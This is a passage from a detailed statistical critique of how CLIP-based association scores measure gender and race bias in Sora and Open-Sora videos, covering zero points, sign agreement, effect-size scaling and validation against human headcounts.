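| Engineer, software developer | Gender | Between 0 and 0.5 | Men in more than 27 of 30 |
| Doctor | Gender | −0.04, or between 0 and 0.5 | Men in more than 27 of 30 |

The only counts that Sun and colleagues give are for the three occupations in which the score and the raters were far apart.

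### The doctors

Raters saw men in more than 27 of the 30 videos for each of doctors, engineers and software developers. A score that tracked the number of men should have been large for all three, but Sun and colleagues write in their discussion that the effect sizes were small to medium, between 0 and 0.5.

The caption of an illustration in their appendix gives a different effect size for doctors, −0.04, which is outside the range in the discussion and on the other side of zero. The difference in size is trivial, but the sign determines whether doctors fail the directional check. At −0.04, the score leans very slightly towards women, even though nearly everyone in the videos looks like a man. The footnote would still exclude doctors from the claim of agreement, because an effect that small is not significant.

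Sun and colleagues blame clothing. Their occupation prompts did not mention gender, and their reference videos showed men and women with no stated job, so whatever Sora added to make someone look like a doctor could also affect the similarity to the reference videos. Suppose a man's face raises the score of a doctor video by 0.03, and a white coat lowers it by 0.03 because it resembles the clothes in the women's videos. The score is then zero. By the same reasoning, a set of doctors with equal numbers of men and women would score below zero.

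To test this, the researchers generated new reference videos with prompts for "a male doctor" and "a female doctor". Both groups now wear the clothes Sora generates for doctors, so clothing mostly stops affecting the score. In the example above, the coat no longer matters and the face still contributes 0.03. With these references, the effect size for doctors rose above 0.8 (p < 0.01), in line with what raters had seen.

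The rerun is good evidence that the original reference sets were at fault, but weaker evidence about clothing, because the new references also match the doctor videos in anything else Sora associates with doctors, such as glasses or age. A direct test would change only the clothes. A higher d could also come partly from a smaller spread among the 30 scores, and Sun and colleagues do not report the mean and spread separately.

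They describe running this extra analysis for all three occupations but give a result only for doctors. They also ran it only where the human counts had already shown a problem. If clothing can hide a lean towards men among doctors, it could also exaggerate a lean towards women among nurses or housekeepers, where the sign would still look right. Matched references for all 17 occupations would show how much the scores depend on details like clothing.

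### Thirty videos with richer scenes

Most people don't ask a video generator for a face on a grey background, so Sun and colleagues made 30 more videos with more detailed prompts, five for each of six subjects: librarian, postal service worker, lawyer, airline pilot, Nobel physics laureate and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The prompts described scenes such as the lawyer crossing a courtroom or the pilot talking to air traffic control, and also each subject eating lunch.

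The researchers collected labels for these videos instead of totals. Three raters first judged whether each video showed a recognisable person and matched its prompt. They then gave the person's perceived gender and race, with "Other" and "Can't answer" as options. The majority answer became the label.

For videos associated with European Americans, the labels matched the expected direction more than 90 per cent of the time. There were ten such videos, because the researchers had paired two of the subjects, the lawyer and the physics laureate, with European Americans. All ten must therefore have matched, unless the percentage refers to the 30 individual answers. Sun and colleagues give no percentage for videos associated with African Americans. They report only that the labels were similar to the original scores, which had been low or negligible.

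Fleiss' kappa measured how well the three raters agreed with each other, not with CLIP. It was 0.83 for race and 1 for gender, so the raters never differed on anyone's gender.

Sun and colleagues compared the labels for the richer videos with the CLIP scores of the original grey-background videos. They report no CLIP scores for the richer videos themselves. The comparison therefore tests whether Sora keeps the same tendencies when it generates a whole scene, and it seems to for lawyers and physics laureates. It does not test whether an association score still works when the frame contains a courtroom or a cockpit. That would be a harder test because the method relies on simple, nearly still videos.

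### Scoring the prompt instead of the video

In the same month, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRT2V*, compared an embedding score for prompts with gender shares in videos from another generator, Open-Sora, an open-source system separate from OpenAI's Sora. A generator of this type uses the prompt's embedding at every step as it turns random noise into a video. If the embedding of "a doctor is working" is closer to that of "a male doctor is working" than to that of the female version, the videos may also show more male doctors.

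Zhong and colleagues took 16 occupations and embedded three versions of each prompt with CLIP's text encoder: one neutral, one with "male" and one with "female". Their first measure has the same form as an association score:

bias index = neutral · male − neutral · female

Each word here stands for the embedding of that version, and the dot is the dot product. They then took the direction from the female version to the male version for every occupation and combined the 16 directions into one gender axis, weighting occupations with a larger bias index more heavily. The final score is the position of the neutral prompt along that axis. Because "male doctor" and "female doctor" share an occupation, this design holds occupation constant from the start, a control that Sun and colleagues added later for doctors.

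The researchers generated 100 videos from neutral prompts for each of four occupations. Most videos of each occupation showed the gender its score leaned toward, which was male for chief executives and doctors and female for nurses and teachers. When a prompt specified a gender, the videos showed that gender. Zhong and colleagues write that the gender shares "closely track" the scores, but they chose four occupations with well-known imbalances and do not say who or what labelled the 400 videos from neutral prompts.

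Human labels came in at a later stage, with a separate batch of 60 videos per occupation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model labelled each video as showing a woman, a man, both or neither clearly, and people answered the same question. The researchers summarised each set of labels with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the observed shares p are from an even split q:

D = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

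Here m is the average of p and q, and KL(p, m) is the sum of p × ln(p / m) over the two genders. If men and women appear equally often, D is 0. If every video shows a man, p is (1, 0), m is (0.75, 0.25), and D is half of 0.288 plus half of 0.144, or 0.216, which is the highest possible value.

The last two columns of the table convert the divergences back into approximate shares, treating each batch as a single pool.

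| Occupation | D, Gemini labels | D, human labels | Larger gender's share, Gemini | Larger gender's share, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 0.135 | 0.216 | 94% | 100% |
| Doctor | 0.107 | 0.153 | 91% | 96% |
| Nurse | 0.172 | 0.192 | 98% | 99% |
| Teacher | 0.007 | 0.009 | 62% | 63% |

Human ratings showed more gender imbalance than Gemini's in all four occupations. For chief executives, the human raters saw only one gender. Teachers were much closer to an even split than "mostly female" suggests, although that phrase referred to the earlier batch of videos. The divergence would be the same for 63 per cent women as for 63 per cent men, so it cannot confirm the direction of a score by itself.

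Human labels changed one of the study's conclusions about methods for reducing bias. One method, FairDiff, randomly adds "male person" or "female person" to the prompt. With Gemini's labels, FairDiff raised the divergence for teachers from 0.007 to 0.036, which Zhong and colleagues cite as over-correction. With human labels, the divergence fell from 0.009 to 0.002, so the videos became more balanced. The study does not report how well its human labellers agreed, so it is hard to know how reliable such a small difference is.

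Changing the prompt's embedding gives better evidence than the correlation across four occupations that gender information in the embedding affects who appears on screen. Zhong and colleagues' method moves the embedding away from the gender it leans towards. For chief executives, the divergence in human labels then fell from 0.216 to 0.045, roughly from everyone being one gender to four in five. The correlation could have other causes, but here only the treatment of the prompt had changed. This result doesn't validate scores calculated from finished videos, which depend on CLIP's image encoder and on everything visible in the frame.

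### Sora's closure and the missing counts

Researchers can still run Open-Sora, but they can no longer repeat the Sora study from the beginning. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the Sora app, API and website. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to a shortage of computing power and a shift towards business products.

The version that Sun and colleagues tested was probably no longer available by then, at least in the United States. They appear to have tested Sora 1, since they call Sora 2 a newer variant and say that Sora had no public API, whereas OpenAI opened an API for Sora 2 in October 2025, according to TechInformed (2026). OpenAI withdrew Sora 1 from US users on March 13, and a notice on its community forum, *Sora 1 Sunset for US users on March 13, 2026*, warned that all images and videos would be removed. Sora 1 remained available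 in some other countries for a time, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI sunsets Sora app after 6 months of scrutiny* (2026).

Sora's website and app closed on April 26, nearly three months before the Sora study appeared in the conference proceedings on July 15. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* (2026) gave September 24 as the API's end date and stated that the company would permanently delete users' data after any final export period.

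No one can therefore generate 30 new videos of doctors with the same public product to see whether the −0.04 recurs. Applying the method to another generator would test the method but not the findings about Sora. Checking those findings now requires the original videos. Sun and colleagues downloaded every video, so their copies may still exist even though the service does not. With those files, other researchers could recalculate the scores with a different version of CLIP, build matched reference sets from existing videos where possible, and have new raters label each video separately.

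Sun and colleagues' statements about access are inconsistent. In a footnote in both versions of the paper, they give a GitHub address for "our code and data", but they don't specify there whether the data include the videos or only their embeddings. In the appendix to the January version, they say they will release the human counts "upon publication". The proceedings version omits the appendices, so it lacks the description of the counting procedure, the figure of −0.04 and the account of the rerun, and it doesn't include the counts either. Readers could check the claimed agreement from a table of 24 rows, with two scores and two counts in each.

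## What agreement on direction shows

Sun and colleagues write that they validated their CLIP results with human annotators, because the scores and the headcounts pointed the same way. For gender, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The score's sign shows whether the videos lean towards men or women.
2. The raters' count also has a direction, towards more men or fewer.
3. The two match across the sets of videos.
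4. So the score measures the gender bias in the videos.

The conclusion also depends on three assumptions that the premises don't state: a score of zero means men and women appear equally often, "more men" means the same thing for the count as for the score, and there are too many matches to attribute to chance.

### Where the score changes sign

A score of zero means that a video is, on average, equally similar to the two reference sets. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) defines a word as unbiased when it is equally similar to both groups, so under that definition a score of zero means no bias. Nothing in the formula ties equal similarity to equal numbers of men and women.

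Take one occupation, and let m be the average score of the videos that show men and w the average score of those that show women. If a share p of the videos shows men, the mean score of the set is

p × m + (1 − p) × w = w + p(m − w)

This equals zero when

p = −w / (m − w)

If m is 0.01 and w is −0.01, the sign changes at p = 0.5, as expected. If m is 0.001 and w is −0.020, it changes at p = 0.020 / 0.021, or about 95 per cent men. A set with 28 men and 2 women then has a mean score of −0.0004, which leans slightly towards women.

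These values are invented, but with a standard deviation of 0.010 within the set, they give an effect size of −0.04, which matches the figure for doctors in the appendix. CLIP could therefore separate male from female doctors well and still give a mostly male set a negative score.

When m and w lie on the same side of zero, no mixture of men and women changes the sign. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) produced this situation with words in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*. They scored more than 4,000 words by their similarity to "she" minus their similarity to "he". Then they deleted sentences containing "he" from the Wikipedia training text, retrained the embeddings and scored the same words again. In FastText, one of the three kinds of embedding they trained, every word had a female score once "he" was rare enough. In GloVe, "war" and "battle" could score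 as more female than "hostess". People's ratings of how masculine or feminine these words are came from an earlier survey, so they did not change.

In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) ran a useful control by shuffling all the words of Wikipedia at random, which removes any real link between a word and its context. Frequent words still had male scores. Videos have no word frequency, so it can't affect the scores in the Sora study. Researchers could still run a similar control by scoring clips with no people in them against the same reference sets, though the offset for these clips might differ from the offset for faces.

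For video, a likelier cause is that one reference set is more uniform than the other. Write S(M,M) for the average cosine between two videos of men, S(W,W) for two videos of women and S(M,W) for one of each. If the occupation videos resemble the reference videos, then m = S(M,M) − S(M,W) and w = S(M,W) − S(W,W), and the sign changes at

p = (S(W,W) − S(M,W)) / (S(M,M) + S(W,W) − 2 × S(M,W))

If the average similarity is 0.80 among men, 0.84 among women and 0.76 between men and women, the score is zero when the proportion of men, p, is 0.08 / 0.12. The set must therefore be more than two-thirds men for its score to be positive.

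*Towards Fair Face Verification* (2023) did find higher similarity among women's faces than among men's. For race, *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) found that images classified as Black were more alike than images of other groups, in all three generators tested. The same study measured how much more alike images are within a group than across groups. For faces from one version of Stable Diffusion, this gap was 0.107 for White and 0.065 for Asian images. A score comparing White with Asian faces would then change sign at about 38 per cent White. (That is a rough figure, because the study compared each group with all the others together.)

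If Sora's videos of African Americans are also unusually alike, a mix of the two groups would score above zero only if more than half of it showed European Americans. The positive race scores would then understate the lean toward European Americans. No one has reported measuring this similarity for Sora.

The zero point can also differ between occupations, since clothing and other details come with the job. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) deals with a similar problem in detecting AI-generated images, where image type and content shift a score meant to separate generated images from real ones. The researchers measure that shift on real images alone, and point out that this doesn't show where generated images of the same type will lie. Similarly, knowing how far a white coat moves a man's score doesn't tell us how far it moves a woman's, so both m and w have to come from doctors.

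One remedy is to subtract a baseline. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) found that CLIP's similarity between a face and a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a person", was higher for Asian women and lower for Black men than for other groups. The researchers subtracted each image's similarity to the neutral prompt before comparing groups. For an occupation score, the equivalent baseline would be the mean score of a set with equal numbers of men and women in that job. In the doctor example this mean is −0.0095, and after subtracting it the score changes sign at 50 per cent men instead of 95.

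Psychologists have argued about the zero point of the Implicit Association Test for similar reasons. *Toward a Meaningful Metric of Implicit Prejudice* calls the test's scale "right biased" because people whose behaviour showed no bias tended to score above zero. Blanton and Jaccard, in *Arbitrary Metrics in Psychology*, accept that a scale with arbitrary units can be used to test theories, but see a problem with using it to judge where a person or group truly stands. The same distinction applies to the Sora scores. Adding a constant to every effect size would not change the correlation of 0.93 with men's share of each occupation, but it could reverse several signs.

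### Signs that are only relative

A score that compares two targets only ranks them. A positive effect size for flowers against insects, for example, does not mean that insects are closer to unpleasant things than to pleasant ones.

Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024) designed ML-EAT, a multilevel version of the test, to separate these cases. Level 1 is the usual effect size. Level 2 scores each target alone, with the same kind of denominator as the single-word test. Level 3 gives the mean and standard deviation of the cosines for each of the four pairings of a target with a reference set. Each of the two targets can lean significantly towards A, towards B or towards neither, so there are nine possible patterns.

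In the table, positive values mean closer to pleasant words. Every value is significant.

| Test | Model | Level 1 | First target alone | Second target alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers against insects | GloVe | 1.50 | 0.60 | −0.69 |
| Young against old people's names | GloVe | 1.21 | 1.09 | 0.94 |
| White against Black people, plain words | CLIP | 1.05 | −1.27 | −1.40 |
| White against Black people, longer prompt | CLIP | −1.20 | −0.94 | −0.87 |

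Wolfe and colleagues reran ten tests from the original word study. Only two, flowers against insects and instruments against weapons, had targets that leaned significantly in opposite directions. Young and old people's names were both closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, though many readers would take the effect size of 1.21 to mean that old people's names were unpleasant.

The two CLIP rows compare the same photographs with the same words, except that one row puts "a picture that brings to mind" before each word. Adding this phrase reversed the Level 1 sign. The Level 2 signs stayed the same, with both groups closer to unpleasant words in both rows. The average cosines behind these Level 2 results differed by only 0.01 or 0.02.

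The pleasantness results for Sora have this ambiguity because they compare two targets. The effect size of 1.13 for European Americans against African Americans doesn't show that videos of African Americans were closer to unpleasant scenes than to pleasant ones. The occupation scores avoid the ambiguity because they have only one target, as in Level 2, but they still depend on a meaningful zero. In the CLIP test, for example, both groups of faces may have been closer to unpleasant words for a reason unrelated to attitudes to people.

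Even a correct score of zero can describe different situations. Fifteen obvious men and fifteen obvious women could average zero, and so could thirty people whose gender no viewer could guess. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by labelling opposing cultural values in images separately. An image can support one value, the other, both or neither, and "neither" isn't treated as neutral. An association score loses that information because it subtracts one similarity from the other.

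### What counts as more men

Sun and colleagues expected a positive gender score to go with "a higher number of men" but did not say what the number should be higher than. A set can pass or fail depending on the comparison used.

If raters see 18 men in 30 doctor videos, a positive score would match because more than half are men. But 18 is fewer than the 19 men expected from US employment figures, and it could also be well below the average for the other occupations. By either of those standards, a negative score would match. A researcher who hasn't fixed the standard in advance could therefore count either sign as a success. The argument above only works with half as the standard, because the score is supposed to show which group the videos favour.

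A count of 18 men in 30 videos also leaves it uncertain whether the generator favours men. The 95 per cent Wilson confidence interval for the share of men it produces runs from about 42 to 75 per cent, which includes an even split. With 30 videos, the interval excludes 50 per cent only when at least 21 people appear to be of one gender. A generator that showed men 60 per cent of the time would still produce a set with more women than men about 10 per cent of the time, and a tie about 8 per cent of the time.

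This uncertainty matters more for claims about what Sora tends to generate than for checking the score. CLIP and the raters assessed the same 30 videos, and 18 men is a majority of those 30 whatever Sora would have generated next. The main risk in checking the score is mislabelling. With 16 men and 14 women, one wrong label can produce a tie and two can reverse the direction.

### How often signs match by luck

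Suppose raters see mostly men in 20 of 24 video sets and mostly women in the other four. A rule that labels every set "male" agrees with the raters in 83 per cent of the sets but has a kappa of 0.

The rule that always answers "male" would easily pass the sign test, a standard check on a run of matches. The test gives the probability of getting at least the observed number of matches if each comparison were a fair coin toss. With 24 sets, the probability of 17 or more matches is about 3 per cent, which is already significant in a one-sided test, and the probability of 20 or more is below 0.1 per cent. But a fair coin is the wrong comparison when most sets lean the same way.

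A better comparison keeps the number of positive and negative scores fixed and shuffles which sets they belong to. If four of the 24 scores are negative and raters see mostly women in four of the sets, there are 10,626 ways to assign the negative scores, and only one matches the raters perfectly.

| Sets with mostly women, out of 24 | Agreement if the answer is always "male" | Probability of a perfect match after shuffling |
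|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Certain |
| 1 | 96% | 1 in 24 |
| 2 | 92% | 1 in 276 |
| 4 | 83% | 1 in 10,626 |
| 12 | 50% | 1 in 2.7 million |

Almost all the evidence comes from the sets that go against the majority. The Sora study had very few of these for race. Of the 16 race scores that Sun and colleagues describe in words, only the Peace Prize's was negative. If the raters' counts had the same pattern, always choosing "European American" would match 15 of the 16 sets. A score that placed its one exception at random would match all 16 one time in 16, just short of the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. If the Peace Prize was excluded because its score was not significant, a perfect match on the rest would be no evidence that the score can tell the two groups apart.

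Gender is a better test, because the scores for nurses and elementary school teachers were negative while those for most male-associated jobs were positive. Even a few correctly placed exceptions would be hard to explain by luck. But the sets of videos are not independent. They are all compared with the same reference videos of men and women, so an oddity in those references would move every gender score in the same direction. Counting gender and race as 48 comparisons would exaggerate the evidence further, because it would count each set of videos twice.

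Uneven base rates can also make disagreement look rarer than it is. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two AI models judge whether pictures from the generator Qwen-Image showed a stereotype, its opposite or neither. On prompts that left the matter open, the two judges contradicted each other on only 0.8 per cent of images. But one judge labelled only 5.4 per cent of images as the opposite of the stereotype, and the other only 3.5 per cent. If they had assigned labels at random at the same rates, they would have contradicted each other on only about 3.8 per cent of images. The judges did better than chance, but by less than the 0.8 per cent figure alone suggests.

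### Significant sets and errors of sign

Restricting the comparison to sets with significant scores raises the match rate without improving the score. Suppose 16 of 24 sets have scores far from zero and all 16 match the raters, while the other eight have scores near zero and four of them match. The match rate is 83 per cent for all 24 sets and 100 per cent for the 16.

The restriction also excludes the doctors, even though a check should catch that kind of failure. A researcher could keep them in by choosing sets by headcount, for example by including every set in which raters saw at least 21 people of one gender, whatever its score.

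Small scores call for caution, though, because random variation can easily reverse their signs. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, define the Type S (sign) error rate as the probability that a result has the wrong sign, given that it is statistically significant. The rate depends on how many standard errors the true effect is from zero. At 2.8 standard errors, a study has an 80 per cent chance of a significant result, and the Type S error rate is about one in a million. At 0.65 standard errors, the chance of a significant result is only 10 per cent, and below that level sign errors become a serious problem.

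Gelman and Carlin discuss a study of almost 3,000 people which reported that very attractive parents had more daughters. The difference was 8 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.3. Other research on sex ratios suggested that any real difference was far smaller. If it were 0.1 points, the estimate would have the wrong sign 46 per cent of the time when it was significant and 49 per cent of the time when it was not, so its sign would be almost no evidence of the real difference's direction.

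For 30 videos, the standard error of an effect size near zero is about 1/√30, or 0.18. A true effect size of 0.5 is about 2.7 standard errors from zero, so a significant result with the wrong sign would be extremely unlikely. A true effect size of 0.05 is only 0.27 standard errors from zero, so the observed sign would be wrong about 39 per cent of the time, or 22 per cent of the time among significant results. Limiting the check to significant sets therefore protects against noise, provided that most true effects are not tiny.

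These calculations assume that the estimate is right on average. Generating more videos reduces noise but doesn't correct a misplaced zero. In the earlier example, 3,000 doctor videos with 2,800 men would still have an effect size of −0.04, but the standard error would fall to about 0.018. The score would then be significantly negative even though 93 per cent of the videos showed men.

Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, calls the idea of Type S errors conceptually incoherent and argues that it merely renames error rates researchers already use. In a reply below the post, Gelman says he and his colleagues developed these measures mainly to understand what happens when people select results for significance. That kind of selection is at issue here, so the idea seems useful even if Lakens is right about its place in general practice.

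*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* recommends testing against a minimum effect instead of zero. The edge of Sun and colleagues' neutral range, 0.2, could serve as that minimum. A set of 30 videos would need an observed effect size of roughly 0.5 to show that its true effect size was above 0.2. The average effect size is above this threshold for White-associated occupations (0.93) but below it for Black-associated occupations (0.27).

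### Sets that would make a harder test

A match on direction is still useful for ruling out gross errors. If a researcher had swapped the reference sets, every sign would be reversed. If the embeddings carried no information about gender or anything correlated with it, the scores would be unlikely to separate nurses from pilots. A score that passes this check can reasonably be used to pick the most lopsided sets out of thousands to send to human raters. It can't show that the remaining sets are balanced, because a set with a near-zero score may still have a large majority of one gender.

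To show that the score measures who appears in the videos, researchers need to test it on sets where a score that measures something else would probably fail. A score that responded only to uniforms could get the right sign for both nurses and pilots, because nurses are usually women and pilots are usually men. With sets of male nurses and female pilots, the sign should reverse if the score depends on faces and stay the same if it depends on uniforms.

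Such sets can be hard to produce. Dai and colleagues wrote three prompts for each of 1,831 scenes: one neutral, one asking for the stereotype and one asking for its opposite. In the scenes where Qwen-Image always showed the stereotype by default, it followed 97 per cent of requests for the stereotype and 54 per cent of requests for its opposite. When asked for a woman working as a mover, it drew a man in every sampled image. Researchers therefore can't assume that a video prompted as "a female pilot" shows a woman, and need raters to label what appears. Those raters should work without seeing the prompt type, as Dai and colleagues' twelve raters did in a check on 100 scenes.

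Balanced sets would locate the zero point, and Sun and colleagues may already have the videos to make them. Scoring the rerun's videos of male and female doctors against the original reference sets would give m and w for doctors directly. Mixing these videos in different proportions, from all women to all men, would show where the sign changes, and this wouldn't require access to Sora. The explicit prompts may have produced more stereotypically masculine and feminine doctors than the ordinary prompt did, so the result might not hold exactly for the ordinary prompt.

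Sets close to an even split are the hardest, and even a good score will get some of them wrong. Suppose the zero point is exactly at 50 per cent, the average scores of men and women differ by 0.021, and scores within each gender have a standard deviation of 0.0085. The sign would then be right about 91 per cent of the time for sets of 30 with 18 men, but only about 67 per cent of the time for sets with 16. It would therefore be unfair to demand a perfect match, and the pattern of errors is more informative. If the zero is well placed, small male majorities and small female majorities should produce wrong signs about equally often. If nearly all the errors occur in sets with a small male majority, the zero is too far towards the male end.

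## What agreement on magnitude would require

Sun and colleagues write that their method reproduces the "directionality and magnitude" of known associations. Their headcounts can support only the claim about direction, because the researchers compared the counts with the signs of the scores, not their sizes. For magnitude, they rely mostly on correlations with pleasantness ratings, employment figures and lists of laureates, which can be perfect even when the scores misstate the magnitude for nearly every set.

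### Four levels of agreement

An effect size and a headcount have different units, so comparing their values requires a conversion. Suppose a formula turns each score into an estimated percentage of men. Sign agreement measures whether these estimates fall on the same side of 50 per cent as the raters' counts, which is the weakest claim. Spearman's ρ, the correlation between two rankings, tests the stronger claim that the estimates and counts put the sets in the same order. Pearson's r measures how closely the estimates and counts follow a straight line, whatever its slope.

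The strongest claim is that the estimates equal the counts, apart from small errors. One way to check is to calculate limits of agreement, the mean difference plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences, which should contain about 95 per cent of the differences. Another is the concordance coefficient:

ρc = 2 × cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (mean of x − mean of y)²)

This equals 1 only if every estimate matches its count. The table applies these statistics to four invented sets of estimates.

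| | Percentage of men in five sets | Signs matched | Spearman | Pearson | Concordance | Limits of agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 10, 30, 60, 70, 90 | | | | | |
| Estimate A | 40, 20, 90, 60, 70 | 5 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.66 | −43 to 51 |
| Estimate B | 45, 48, 51, 52, 95 | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.67 | −35 to 48 |
| Estimate C | 42, 46, 52, 54, 58 | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | −52 to 48 |
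| Estimate D | 12, 28, 58, 73, 88 | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −5 to 5 |

Estimate C has a perfect correlation but puts a set with 10 per cent men at 42 per cent and a set with 90 per cent men at 58 per cent. Its concordance is lower than that of estimate A, even though A gets the order wrong. A high correlation also does not guarantee matching signs.

In real data, too, two scores can agree on direction and correlate about equally well on two datasets, yet differ much more in magnitude on one of them. *Gender Bias in Masked Language Models for Multiple Languages* (Kaneko, Imankulova and colleagues, 2022) compared a new bias score for language models with an established one on two hand-made collections of sentences. On both collections, the scores agreed on direction 72 per cent of the time and had a Spearman correlation of 0.41. Pearson's r was 0.63 on one and 0.62 on the other. But the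 average difference between the scores was 2.36 points on the first collection and 5.04 on the second.

### Why an effect size is not a headcount

Because of its denominator, the single-target effect size depends on how varied the videos are as well as on who appears in them. As before, let p be the share of videos that show men, and m and w the average scores of videos of men and of women. Let τ be the standard deviation of the scores within each gender. Then

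d = (w + p(m − w)) / √(τ² + p(1 − p)(m − w)²)

The second term under the root is the extra spread from mixing men and women. The table gives d when m is 0.01 and w is −0.01. These values put the zero point at 50 per cent.

| Share of men | Uniform videos (τ = 0.005) | τ = 0.010 | Varied videos (τ = 0.020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
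| 90% | 1.02 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

An effect size of 0.5 could therefore mean 75 per cent men in a uniform set, about 82 per cent in the middle case or 100 per cent in a varied set. The relation is also curved, because among uniform videos d rises more between 90 and 100 per cent than between 50 and 80.

This suggests another possible reason why Sora's engineers and software developers had low scores although nearly all of them looked like men. If the videos varied widely, the scores could be low even if clothing had no effect and the zero point was in the right place. However, this variation cannot explain the negative score for doctors, because it doesn't affect the sign.

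The two-target version has a different scale because of its ceiling of 2, which compresses large gaps. If D is the gap measured in standard deviations within each set, and the sets are equal in size and spread, then

d = D / √(1 + D²/4)

The effect size of 1.54 for flowers against insects corresponds to a gap of about 2.4 within-set standard deviations. The effect size of 1.13 for the pleasantness of European Americans against African Americans corresponds to a gap of about 1.4. The first gap is nearly 1.8 times the second, although the first effect size is less than 1.4 times the second.

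The labels "small", "medium" and "large" don't solve this problem, because they describe distances relative to spread, not what a viewer would notice. The cut-offs also mean slightly different things here than they do for Cohen's d, which normally uses the spread within groups. Sun and colleagues scored videos of lakes, beaches, rainbows, penguins and fireworks for pleasantness, and none had an effect size above 0.50, while their White-associated occupations averaged 0.93 on race. The higher score shouldn't be taken to mean that the people in the occupation videos look more European American than a rainbow looks pleasant.

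### Comparing effect sizes across tests

The original word test was first used to show that biases known from psychology also appear in embeddings. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues recount in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) that researchers later came, by a "somewhat muddy logical journey", to use it to predict how biased an embedding model is. Predicting how biased a model is requires comparable magnitudes.

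Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, showed how badly comparability can fail. If each target set contains one word, the standard deviation of the two scores is half the distance between them. Dividing the distance by half of itself always gives 2 or −2. When they compared "dog" with "cat", a difference of 0.001 between the scores gave an effect size of 2.0, and a difference of −0.075, with other reference words, gave −2.0. (With n − 1 in the standard deviation, the values would be 1.41 and −1.41, but they would still be constant.)

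Published tests usually have eight or more words in each target set, and the Sora study has 30 videos, so this is an extreme case. Larger sets have a milder version of the problem. If set X has scores of 1, 1, 9 and 9, in hundredths, and set Y has the same scores with minus signs, every item in X scores above every item in Y, and d is 1.56. If X instead has scores of 6, 6, 6 and −1, and Y again has the negatives, the sets overlap, but d rises to 1.63 because most of the scores within each set are closer together.

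Schröder and colleagues found this pattern in DistilBERT, a small language model. They scored two selections of stereotypically male and female job titles, and the selection that separated the two groups more clearly had the lower effect size.

They also set two mathematical requirements for a score. A score is "magnitude-comparable" if its highest and lowest possible values don't depend on the reference sets. It is "trustworthy" if it equals its no-bias value only when every item is equally similar to both groups. The score for a single item, s, is trustworthy but not magnitude-comparable, because its maximum is the length of m(A) − m(B), the difference between the average embeddings of the two reference sets. A model that places men and women far apart can therefore give higher scores than one that places them close together. The two-target effect size is magnitude-comparable, since it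 always lies between −2 and 2, but it is not trustworthy, because individual biases can cancel out. *The SAME score* (2022) adds that the effect size does not respond to skew, a lean that both targets share.

Equal values can indicate different amounts of bias even when the range is the same, as the DistilBERT example shows. Schröder and colleagues conclude that the test is useful for confirming that a bias exists but not for measuring its size. They allow that a large difference between two effect sizes probably reflects a real difference in bias.

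A more recent objection concerns the cosines themselves. In many models, embeddings crowd into a narrow cone, so even unrelated words have a high cosine similarity. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, sampled 2,000 embeddings from the language model GPT-2 and found an average cosine of 0.997 between pairs. To correct this, they transformed each embedding x into

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

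where μ is the average embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the dimensions vary together. The transformation, called whitening, gives every direction in the space the same variance.

They then ran ten standard word tests on seven models, before and after whitening. In 22 of the 70 cases the result gained or lost statistical significance, and in another 7 the effect size moved by more than 0.5. For GloVe, the effect size on one test of European American and African American names fell from 0.95 to 0.24. For GPT-2, the effect size on the test comparing musical instruments with weapons changed sign, from −0.87 to 1.05.

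Whether the new values are more accurate depends on the model. Whitening raised the correlation between GPT-2's cosines and people's ratings of word similarity from 0.26 to 0.62, but lowered it from 0.69 to 0.66 for word2vec, which already had little crowding. Ono and colleagues list VEAT among the methods exposed to this distortion, but all seven of their models process text. Rescoring the Sora videos with whitened CLIP embeddings would show how far their effect sizes depend on the distortion.

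### The correlation with pleasantness ratings

To validate their score, Sun and colleagues made videos of ten subjects from OASIS, a set of photographs that people have rated for pleasantness. They picked five subjects with very high ratings and five with very low ones, and left out some subjects, such as dead bodies, for ethical reasons. The correlation between the ratings and the effect sizes was 0.91.

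| Subject | Mean human rating | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Lake | 6.41 | 0.47 |
| Beach | 6.37 | 0.49 |
| Fireworks | 6.27 | 0.40 |
| Rainbow | 6.26 | 0.50 |
| Penguin | 6.21 | 0.09 |
| Animal carcass | 1.62 | −0.53 |
| Garbage dump | 1.60 | −0.55 |
| Fire | 1.47 | −0.29 |
| Tumor | 1.40 | −0.23 |
| War | 1.39 | −0.93 |

All ten signs are right, which is good evidence on direction. But the ratings form two tight clusters almost five points apart, and the correlation comes almost entirely from the gap between them. If we replaced the ratings with 1 for every pleasant subject and 0 for every unpleasant one, r would still be 0.91.

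Magnitude has to show up within the clusters. Pearson's r is the sum of the products of the two variables' deviations from their means, divided by the square root of the product of their sums of squares. For the pleasant subjects this is

r = 0.0381 / √(0.0275 × 0.1186) = 0.67

and for the unpleasant ones

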